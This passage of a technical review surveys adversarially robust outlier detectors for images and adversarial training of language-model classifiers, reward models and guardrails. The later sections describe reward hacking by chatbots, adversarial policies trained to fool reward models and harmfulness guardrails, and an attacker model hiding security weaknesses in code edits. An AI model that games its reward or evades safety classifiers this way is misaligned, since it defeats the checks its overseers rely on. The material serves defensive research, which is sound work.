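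Averages can also hide gaps in coverage. On CIFAR-100, plain softmax confidence accepted 76.0% of images from iSUN and 81.7% from Places365, both sets of scene photographs. BOOD reduced these rates to 0.2% for iSUN but only to 40.6% for Places365, and SBOG reduced them to 0.1% and 47.5%. Neither method generates more outliers in the region it has missed, because the detector's errors don't affect where the method generates them.

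## Searching for the worst input near each outlier

An optimiser can target the detector's mistakes without a second network. It applies the inner search of adversarial training to outliers, altering each one to raise the detector's confidence. The detector then trains on the altered outliers.

A generator can produce kinds of image that nobody has collected, but the search has to stay near the outlier it starts from. It avoids mode collapse because it runs separately for each outlier. A typical limit for CIFAR-10 is a distance of 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 such values, so spreading a change of that size evenly would move each by 0.018, less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps. An all-black image is 55 units from an all-white one. The search therefore cannot turn a house number into a fox, and the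 outlier set must already include foxes if the detector is to train on them.

The limit also prevents the failure that a perfect generator causes. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class, using altered images from the other classes as negative examples. They point out that this is much like a GAN, and that without a limit the altered images could match real images of the detector's class.

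### ACET

Hein and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2018 under the name adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). With $f_k$ for the probability of class $k$, the classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[\max_{\|u-x'\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\,\log f_k(u)\right]$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss on unaltered images. In the right-hand term, $x'$ is an outlier and $u$ is an altered version of it within distance $\epsilon$. The maximum over $k$ gives the network's confidence in its most likely class, and the maximum over $u$ finds the altered version where that confidence is highest. The term is smallest when confidence is $1/K$ throughout the neighbourhood of every outlier. Without the maximum over $u$, it would be a form of outlier exposure.

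Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers. They made half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixel values, then blurred them all. The search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Such a large change is safe for noise because the result still looks like noise. If an outlier started closer to the data, the search might turn it into an image that belongs to a class, such as a dog, and training would then push the classifier to be unconfident about it.

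On CIFAR-10, training with the search greatly improved detection of inputs like those used in training. When Hein and colleagues altered test noise with a search five times as long as the one in training, the AUROC was 3.5% for an ordinary classifier, 3.2% for one trained on unaltered noise and 99.9% for ACET, which was trained with the search. This training did not improve detection of photographs of unfamiliar classes. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the three classifiers scored 85.6%, 85.0% and 85.2%, respectively.

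### RATIO

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, changed ACET by using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers instead of noise and by replacing the maximum over classes with the penalty from outlier exposure. Both penalties are lowest at uniform confidence, but Augustin and colleagues found the original harder to optimise. This may be because the original gives almost no correction when the network is highly confident on an outlier. For example, if a two-class network outputs (0.99, 0.01) on an outlier, the original penalty has a slope of 0.01 with respect to the gap between the logits, compared with 0.49 for the replacement.

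Their own method, RATIO, also searches near the training images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[\max_{\|u-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log f_y(u)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[\max_{\|u-x'\|_2\le\epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(u)\right]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training, and the right-hand term is the revised ACET penalty. The two limits can differ, and the recommended version for CIFAR-10 uses 0.25 for training images and 1 for outliers. Augustin and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs that the classifier will receive in use.

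They measured detection by worst-case AUROC, which is computed after a search raises the confidence on each test outlier as far as the limit allows. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the ordinary AUROC was 88%. If a search raises all five outliers to a confidence of 0.975, only the in-distribution inputs at 0.99 and 0.98 still rank above them. That leaves 10 of 25 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC falls to 40%. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over several outlier datasets that were not used in training. Accuracy under attack is measured with changes of up to 0.5 to each test image.

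| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training only | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Ordinary training and outlier exposure produce detectors that fail under tiny changes to outliers, but their AUROC on unaltered outliers does not reveal this. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 1.6% would not fix it, since it would then be wrong about the unaltered outliers. Searching near the training images alone helps much less than searching near outliers. Surprisingly, ACET reached 52.3% accuracy under attack without training on altered versions of the training images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that searching near outliers trains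 the network to ignore irrelevant features, and that this carries over to in-distribution images.

Training this way can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. RATIO's error rate on CIFAR-10 is 6.5%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%, and the worst-case AUROC was still only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. On house numbers, ACET did not reduce accuracy, which was 97.8% compared with 97.3% for ordinary training, and its worst-case AUROC was 96.0%. House numbers look so unlike the outlier photographs that the classifier can reject a wide neighbourhood around each outlier without rejecting genuine digits.

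The difference between ACET and RATIO on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because the ACET classifier was a smaller network. Augustin and colleagues used the smaller network because ACET failed on the larger one.

### When the search stops finding anything

Augustin and colleagues could not get good worst-case detection from ACET with the larger network because "the attack seemed to fail at some point during training". This also happened with the smaller network on CIFAR-100, so they left ACET out of that comparison.

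When a search misses the worst input, the training loss can still be low, so the failure is easy to overlook. Suppose the permitted versions of an outlier lie on a line from −1 to 1, with the outlier at 0. A ten-class network has a confidence of 0.1 everywhere on the line except between 0.7 and 0.9, where its confidence is 0.99. A search that starts at the outlier and follows the slope never moves, because the slope there is zero, and it returns 0.1. The training loss is then as low as it can go, even though the network still has the high confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 that training was supposed to remove. A search from one random starting point would find the peak 10% of the time, and a search from ten would find it 65% of the time.

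This is gradient masking, in which the gradient around an input no longer leads to the nearby inputs on which the model fails. The model then looks robust to a search that relies on the gradient. Removing the peak and hiding it from the search improve the training objective equally, so the network may learn whichever is easier.

Augustin and colleagues do not explain their failed runs, but gradient masking would produce this pattern. Their revised penalty may encourage masking, since its slope is zero when the output is uniform. If the network is already completely unconfident on an outlier, the search has no gradient to follow. RATIO did not have the problem, and Augustin and colleagues think the additional search near the training images stabilised it.

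The search can also fail because of its settings. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that their detectors gained no robustness when trained with the step size Mądry and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10.

The remedy is to test with a different and stronger search than the one used in training. Augustin and colleagues tested accuracy with a combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients and instead tries changes and keeps those that work. For worst-case AUROC, they used 100 gradient steps from each of five random starting points. Even a stronger search can miss failures, so every worst-case AUROC in this field is an upper limit on the true one.

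### Attacking the detector instead of the classifier

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, complain that "robust" has been used both for detecting images altered to fool the classifier and for withstanding images altered to fool the detector itself. They study the first kind of robustness and rate only two of 16 popular detectors as even partly robust.

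The choice strongly affects the results. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) re-tested OSAD, a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier. Its AUROC was 81.3% under that attack but 54.4% under an attack on the detector's own score. Other defences had seemed robust because the tests permitted only very small changes to the input. One of them, ALOE, has the same objective as RATIO but limits the change to each pixel value instead of the overall distance. Its developers had tested it with changes of 1/255.

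Azizmalayeri and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 8/255, which they judged still too small to alter what an image shows. They tested 26 earlier combinations of training method and score, and all 26 had an AUROC below 50% when the search altered the CIFAR-10 test images to look unfamiliar and the outliers to look familiar.

| Detector | Nothing altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
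|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance in feature space | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| Best earlier method under attack | 82.1% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The results in the right-hand column can fairly be called "worse than chance", but they depend on altering both the outliers and the in-distribution images, which in effect doubles the permitted change. With only the outliers altered, 12 of the 26 stayed above 50%. The middle column is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to get an outlier past a detector, since that attacker has no reason to alter anyone else's images. The right-hand column is relevant where an attacker would also gain from false alarms.

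### The adversarially trained discriminator

The last row of the table is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). It brings the generator back. Like OpenGAN, it trains a discriminator on features and uses both real and generated outliers, but it adds a search:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\left[\log\min_{u} D(\phi(u))\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{out}}\left[\log\left(1-\max_{u} D(\phi(u))\right)\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]$$

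The function $\phi$ turns an image into features, and $D$ gives the probability that those features come from the data. The left-hand term searches for the version $u$ of a genuine image that gets the lowest probability from $D$, and the middle term searches for the version of a real outlier that gets the highest. The right-hand term is the ordinary GAN term for generated features, with no search. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the real outliers were photographs of food.

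Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons for not altering the generated outliers. The generator already learns to fool the discriminator, so its outputs are adversarial without further changes. The outputs also keep changing, and it may be impossible for the discriminator to reject a whole neighbourhood around each moving point. In a two-dimensional test, altering the generated points made the discriminator no more robust to altered outliers, but altering the fixed, real outliers helped slightly.

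The evidence from images is thinner than this suggests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared training with and without a search on the generated images only in a version of ATD that generates pixels instead of features. With both sides altered, its AUROC was 54.6% with the search and 56.0% without it. This gap of 1.4 percentage points is a good reason to skip the search and save computing time, but it doesn't prove that the search does harm.

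The feature extractor, a classifier that had already been adversarially trained, with its last layer removed, matters far more. Replacing it with an ordinary classifier cut ATD's AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. When it was kept but the search was dropped from the discriminator's training, AUROC was still 51.1%, higher than for any of the 26 earlier combinations. Much of ATD's robustness therefore comes from features that change only a limited amount when the input changes slightly.

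To check for gradient masking, Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered images to fool seven other detectors and then tested ATD on them. If gradient masking had weakened the direct search, these images might have lowered ATD's AUROC more than the direct search did. They lowered it less, and it stayed between 86.5% and 92.8%. But the images were altered with a single gradient step, so this was not a very demanding test.

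### Where the search should start

ACET's failure on CIFAR-100 suggested that the success of a search depends on the outliers it starts from. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RODEO* with Gaussian distributions. Suppose that genuine inputs are centred at 0 on a line and test outliers at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attacker can move any input by 1. If the training outliers are also centred at 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker can move 16% of the genuine inputs and 16% of the test outliers across it. If the training outliers are centred at 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the attacker can move only 2% of the genuine inputs across it but half of the test outliers. Either boundary would class test outliers centred at −4 as genuine, so the training outliers must also be varied enough to surround the genuine inputs.

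RODEO uses a diffusion model to produce nearby outliers. It looks up words close to the name of the familiar class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds a moderate amount of noise to a real training image. The diffusion model removes the noise while a model that matches pictures with text steers the image towards the new description. Mirzaei and colleagues discard results that still match the original class. They train a classifier with a reject class on the rest, and run the inner search on both training images and outliers.

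They also kept this training fixed and changed only the source of the outliers. The table shows the AUROC with nothing altered and then with both sides altered, for detectors that had to recognise a single familiar kind of image:

| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10 | Head scans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% → 15.2% | 59.0% → 0.5% | 54.8% → 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% → 69.3% | 61.8% → 1.3% | 76.6% → 36.5% |
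| Dream-OOD | 58.2% → 24.7% | 69.9% → 1.2% | 62.4% → 22.7% |
| RODEO | 87.4% → 70.2% | 87.3% → 68.6% | 85.1% → 65.6% |

This is some of the best evidence that generating outliers can be worthwhile, though not for every dataset. For CIFAR-10, an existing collection of photographs worked almost as well as RODEO. For head scans, which no such collection resembles, only RODEO's detector remained effective under attack. But it failed on photographs of industrial products, scoring 14.9% under attack.

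Training this way can greatly lower a detector's score on unaltered images. In the comparison, the detector that did best on unaltered CIFAR-10 images scored 99.6%, 12 percentage points more than RODEO, but it scored 0.3% under attack.

### Robustness without searching near outliers

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, drop the search for the worst input near each outlier. Their method, AROS, starts with a classifier adversarially trained only on familiar images and samples fake outliers in feature space, much as VOS does. It then adds a new component, a network layer that treats each feature vector as the starting position of a moving point and learns a rule for the point's velocity.

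Training encourages real and fake features to settle at separate resting points, and it encourages the rule to pull nearby features back towards those points. For example, suppose a point on a line has its resting point at 0 and a velocity equal to minus its position. If an attacker moves it from 0 to 1, it will be back to $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, after three units of time. A small change to the image should therefore fade before it reaches the detector's output. This is not guaranteed for every altered image, because the theory covers only small displacements around a resting point and training encourages the required conditions without enforcing them.

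Mirzaei and Mathis also re-tested the earlier methods with CIFAR-100 as the only outliers for CIFAR-10, altering both sides by up to 8/255 in a search of 1,000 steps:

| Method | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, both altered |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |

ATD and RODEO had each averaged about 69% in their developers' own tests, which covered several outlier datasets, including handwritten digits that look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. Both did worse than guessing on the hardest of the usual comparisons.

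AROS's margin is so large that one might suspect gradient masking. Anything that makes the detector's output less sensitive to changes in the input also shrinks the gradient used in the search. But the standard search uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient is enough unless it rounds to zero. The combination of four attacks that Augustin and colleagues used, which includes a gradient-free part, lowered the AUROC only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. Both results are evidence against gradient masking.

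The fake outliers contribute little to the AUROC under attack. Removing the rule for sampling them lowered it from 80.1% to 76.5%, whereas removing the stability terms from the loss lowered it to 17.6%.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 80.1% makes many errors at any usable threshold. With the threshold set to identify 95% of the positives, AROS had a false positive rate of 45.2% under attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recommends reporting this rate because AUROC can obscure such errors. Under an intense attack, its detector's false positive rate doubled while the AUROC fell by only 6.72%.

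### Detectors for ready-made classifiers

All these methods require new training, but many users only want to add a score to a classifier they already have. The scores available to them in 2026 are much less robust. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested current scores of this kind on CIFAR-10 in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. When a search altered the outliers by up to 8/255, the AUROC was between 3% and 20%.

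Their remedy, ROSS, adds random noise to an input 25 times and scores each copy. It takes the median score $m$ and the typical deviation from it, $\sigma$, on the theory that scores fluctuate more around outliers. With $t$ for the level that 95% of genuine inputs exceed, the final score is

$$\min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the value Stoica and colleagues use. An input with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.01 gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.4. An input with the same median but a deviation of 0.1 gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5, or 1.05. An input below the threshold gets no bonus however steady its score is, because the network's confidence can also be steadily low for an obvious outlier.

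ROSS raised the AUROC under the same attack from 3% to between 51% and 59%, which is still close to guessing. The main tests also favoured ROSS, because the search followed the gradient of the original score rather than that of the smoothed score ROSS uses. Stoica and colleagues call the method a first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained detectors may do better against stronger attacks.

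*TriScore* (2026) combines three scores and compares the result with fifteen other detectors across 40 pairings of attack and classifier. The combined score had an average AUROC of 62.1% on its weakest classifier, and the best of the other detectors had 59.4% on its own weakest classifier. These figures are not comparable with Stoica and colleagues' because the protocols differ, but neither set suggests that a better formula alone can make a ready-made classifier robust.

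Large pretrained vision models don't solve the problem either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) examines detectors that compare an image's features with those of a few normal examples. This nearest-neighbour comparison provides little usable gradient, so the attack used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate the detector's score. The AUROC still fell from above 75% to between 21% and 34%. With a defence and four normal examples, the AUROC under attack recovered to 76.2% on one dataset of industrial products and to about 60% on two others.

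### Searching through a generator

All of these tests allow only small changes to an image. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) instead search images generated by a GAN trained on the test outliers, for example house numbers. The GAN's generator $g$ turns a list of 64 numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. Changing the code changes the digit, the lettering or the background, and most codes should still produce a house number. The search looks for the code whose image the detector gives the lowest outlier score. Simpler versions start from a real outlier and rotate, shift, stretch or recolour it.

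The detector's score $s(x)$ is higher for inputs that seem less familiar. Following its gradient downward would often end at a local minimum, so Yoon and colleagues use random sampling, drawing codes with probability proportional to $e^{-s(g(z))}$. At each step of a chain, the sampler tries a small random change to the code. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts one that raises the score by 1 with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Accepting some changes that raise the score lets the chain leave a local minimum. After 2,000 steps, the evaluation keeps the most familiar-looking image from each of 5,000 chains. The search uses only the detector's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

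Yoon and colleagues tested 14 detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The table shows the AUROC for house numbers:

| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotated or stretched | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |

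ACET and ATOM both search for the worst input near each outlier during training, and small pixel changes hardly affect them here. Outlier exposure, which has no such search, does badly on the same changes. On generated house numbers, however, ATOM does no better than outlier exposure, and ACET does much worse. ATOM scored the most deceptive house number found as more typical of CIFAR-10 than about 85% of genuine CIFAR-10 images.

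CSI, which learns its features without labels, performed best on the generated house numbers. Its training includes rotations and colour changes, which probably explains its results on altered real images. But it did poorly on generated faces, with an AUROC of 48.4%. Other detectors tended to miss particular kinds of outlier, such as pink and cyan images or faces with a certain expression. Images that fooled one detector often fooled others of similar design, but outlier exposure and CSI each detected the images that fooled the other most.

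The column for small pixel changes is too favourable, because its search used no gradients and could move each pixel value by only 0.01. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' stronger test, ATOM's AUROC on altered outliers was 44.7%. The column for generated images can be too harsh, because a search over codes may end at images that no longer resemble house numbers, and accepting an odd blur is less worrying than accepting a house number. But a rotated house number is still a house number, and rotation alone cut ACET's AUROC by 21 percentage points. Training against the worst input near each outlier protects a detector from the kinds of change the search was allowed to make, but a generator can still be used to find other changes that fool it.

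## Language models as generators and detectors

The image methods could mostly assume that a slightly altered outlier was still an outlier. That assumption is less safe for text, because changing one word can make a threat harmless, and a language model that writes freely may produce acceptable text. Training a detector to reject such text makes the detector worse. A person or an automated judge therefore has to check whether each generated example should be rejected, and any labeling mistakes end up in the training data.

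### Human judges

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as both attackers and judges. They trained a classifier to filter a model that read three sentences of a story and proposed the next. The classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. They first trained it on about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction.

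The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors tried to write injurious passages that the classifier would accept. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested edits. Contractors were supposed to submit a passage only if they believed it was injurious, but human labellers called only 46% of the handwritten training examples injurious. They called 21% of the paraphrases injurious, after the researchers had kept only those the classifier accepted. Some of the original passages may have been harmless too, but labelling every paraphrase as injurious would have mislabelled about four in five.

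After all three rounds, contractors took twice as long to find a passage that fooled the classifier. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, so testing on these stories alone would have shown no benefit from the adversarial training.

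It didn't eliminate failures, which was the original ambition. At 26 minutes each, one person could still find about 90 in a 40-hour week.

### A second reward model as the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced them with a model. Their method, Adv-RM, improves a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and predicts how much people would like the response. Developers train a reward model $R$ on pairs in which people preferred a response $y_w$ to another response $y_l$, by minimising

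$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

After training a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, developers train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As the chatbot's responses become less like the ones people compared, the reward model may overrate them, much as a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar images. The chatbot's scores can then keep rising while its answers get worse, which is known as reward hacking.

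Adv-RM looks for overrated responses before the chatbot finds them. It trains another language model, the adversarial policy, to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a comparison model $R_2$ scores very low. The policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both reward models' scores are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ penalizes responses that score below the threshold. The paper lists $C$ as −25, which works only if $C$ is added instead of subtracted, so the examples here use 25.

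The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12. With a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 1.5 from $R_1$ and −2 from $R_2$ gets a reward of 1.5 + 20 = 21.5. A response that $R_1$ scores at −1 gets −26. The large weight matters because both models can give a response positive scores of different sizes. With scores of 3 from $R_1$ and 1 from $R_2$, the plain difference is 2, but the weighted reward is −7. In a test with simulated preferences, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

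Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the policy's responses that $R_1$ scores above $T(x)$ and for which $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If the two models' scores on ordinary responses were unrelated, $\lambda = 10$ would put the second cut-off at about 20. The response that earned 21.5 would pass, mainly because $R_2$ scores it so low.

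Each response that passes becomes the rejected response in a new training pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one that $R_1$ scores above average for that prompt. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the attack on it. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeds.

### How often the attack was right

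In the simulated setting, a large reward model stood in for human preferences, and two smaller ones were trained on its labels. An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored the response above average but the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts. Training a chatbot against the target for three times the usual number of steps succeeded on fewer than 3%.

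Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the adversarial response was worse than the one it had outscored:

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The choice of judge can change the conclusion. On the 70B model, people confirmed most of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed fewer than a quarter. The language-model judges saw each pair in both orders and had to prefer the same response both times, which lowers their confirmation rates. Bukharin and colleagues say the adversarial responses may also fool these judges. The human figures are more trustworthy, though judging by their standard errors, they probably rest on only about 50 pairs per reward model.

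In the simulated setting, disagreement had almost no relation to quality on ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but it was a useful sign of poor quality on adversarial responses, where disagreement was much larger and the correlation was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the plain disagreement and the weighted gap, so it isn't clear which these figures describe. They conclude that developers should use disagreement to find adversarial examples, and that penalising it throughout a chatbot's training may mostly add noise.

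### When the comparison model is wrong

Neither reward model knows the true quality of a response. The invented scores below, again with a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0, show what can go wrong:

| Situation | True quality | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1-10R_2$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is wrong | Poor | 1.5 | −2.0 | 21.5 | Correctly becomes a rejected example |
| Both are wrong | Poor | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.5 | Never enters the training data |
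| Comparison model is wrong | Good | 1.5 | −2.0 | 21.5 | Wrongly becomes a rejected example |

If both models overrate a poor response, training penalises the policy for producing it and the filter would discard it, so a chatbot could still exploit the error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Shared errors seem especially likely in their simulated setting, where the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data. An attack that finds nothing after two rounds is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the search can't find shared errors.

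When the comparison model is wrong, the scores are the same as in a successful attack, so the method pairs a good response with an ordinary one and trains the new reward model to prefer the ordinary one. People did not confirm 17% of the attacks on the 70B model and 21% of those on the 340B model. These shares roughly indicate how many labels might be unjustified, although the retrained reward models were smaller than these two.

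Despite these risks, the training helped. Chatbots could train against the new reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, according to the paper's summary, or two to three times as many according to its more detailed account of the tests with real preference data. In the simulated setting, the best quality a chatbot reached improved only slightly. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit is therefore longer training without reward hacking, though the method takes about three times as much computation.

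Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting chatbot worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the pairs are too similar, a milder form of the mode collapse seen in image generators.

### Inherited labels

A guardrail is a classifier that checks messages to or from a chatbot for harmful content. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the training of DuoGuard, a small guardrail from 2025 for English, French, German and Spanish. They collected roughly two million examples labelled harmful or harmless, of which 81% were in English. Such examples are scarce in other languages, so they trained a language model to generate more.

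The generator receives a labelled example and instructions to write eight new versions in a chosen language without changing the label. The classifier then predicts whether each version is harmful. Versions where the prediction differs from the original example's label are added to the training data, and the classifier is retrained from scratch. The generator learns to prefer these versions to those where the prediction matches the label.

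This procedure can't distinguish a mistake by the classifier from a mistake by the generator. Suppose the generator turns a harmful request into a harmless one, and the classifier correctly classifies it as harmless. The inherited label is still "harmful", so the procedure rewards the generator and trains the classifier to flag a harmless message. Ziegler and colleagues selected their paraphrases in much the same way, and people judged only 21% of them to be injurious.

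Deng and colleagues reduce this risk with a filter. The generator's original model, from before this training, rates each version's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The filter keeps versions of harmless examples that score 2 or less and versions of harmful examples that score at least 3. But the original model may miss errors made by the generator trained from it, which is the same shared-error problem as in Adv-RM.

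The resulting guardrail has 0.5 billion parameters and averaged an F1 score of 74.9% on six English tests, compared with 63.4% for LlamaGuard 3, which has 8 billion. LlamaGuard 3 did better on two of the tests. The guardrail's training data included the training portions of two of the other tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the generator and classifier against each other. Successive rounds greatly improved results in French, German and Spanish, but 87% of the text generated in round one was in those languages. The additional text might have helped even if none of it had been chosen to fool the classifier.

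### What the convergence proof assumes

Deng and colleagues write the game as

$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\right]-\beta\,KL(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The generator $p_\phi$ produces a text $\tilde{x}$ with the inherited label $y$, and the classifier assigns that label the probability $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$. The generator's objective rewards a low probability and penalizes, with weight $\beta$, moving away from its original distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$. Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and that alternating best responses converge to it quickly.

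The proof treats the players as probability distributions that can take any allowed shape, and it assumes that:

- the set of possible texts is finite;
- the classifier never assigns either label a probability below some positive number $\gamma$;
- every text has at least some positive probability $\alpha$ of being generated;
- each player finds its exact best response every time;
- the weight $\beta$ is large enough.

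The proof requires a very large $\beta$, greater than $4/(\alpha\gamma)$. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$, and with two labels, $\gamma$ is at most one half, so $\beta$ must be more than $8N$, which is 8 million for a million possible texts. The generator's best response multiplies the original probability of each text by $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta$ above 8 million, this barely changes the generator. Even if the classifier gives the inherited label a probability of only 0.001, the text becomes less than one part in a million more likely relative to one that the classifier gets right with certainty.

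The proof therefore covers a game in which the adversary has almost no influence. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the real game may still converge with a smaller weight, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. It also doesn't establish whether the inherited labels are correct.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of guarantee in *MAGIC*. They train an attacker to rewrite requests and a chatbot to answer them safely, updating one while the other stays fixed. They prove that every answer the chatbot gives at equilibrium is safe if a safe refusal is always available. But "safe" here means that the chatbot's reward is not negative, and that reward comes from another guardrail, Qwen3Guard. The theorem therefore guarantees only Qwen3Guard's approval, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can only approximate the equilibrium. Qwen3Guard is also the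 main judge in their tests, so an answer it wrongly approves counts as safe in both training and testing. They did compare some of its verdicts with GPT-4o's.

### Checking what actually happened

Some tasks can be judged without relying on a model's opinion. Prover-verifier games, for example, use problems whose answers a program can check. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to computer security. An attacker model edits a real program and tries to hide a weakness in the change, while a defender model reviews the edit. The attacker gets no reward unless the program builds, passes its tests and does the required job, and an automated test in an isolated container confirms that the weakness is real. The attacker also writes harmless edits, so the defender can't succeed by flagging every edit.

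On four unseen applications, the trained reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless edits) of 64.8%. This was 5.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on security data, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The labels, which are checked by running the code, are dependable only for known kinds of weakness at sites the researchers have prepared.

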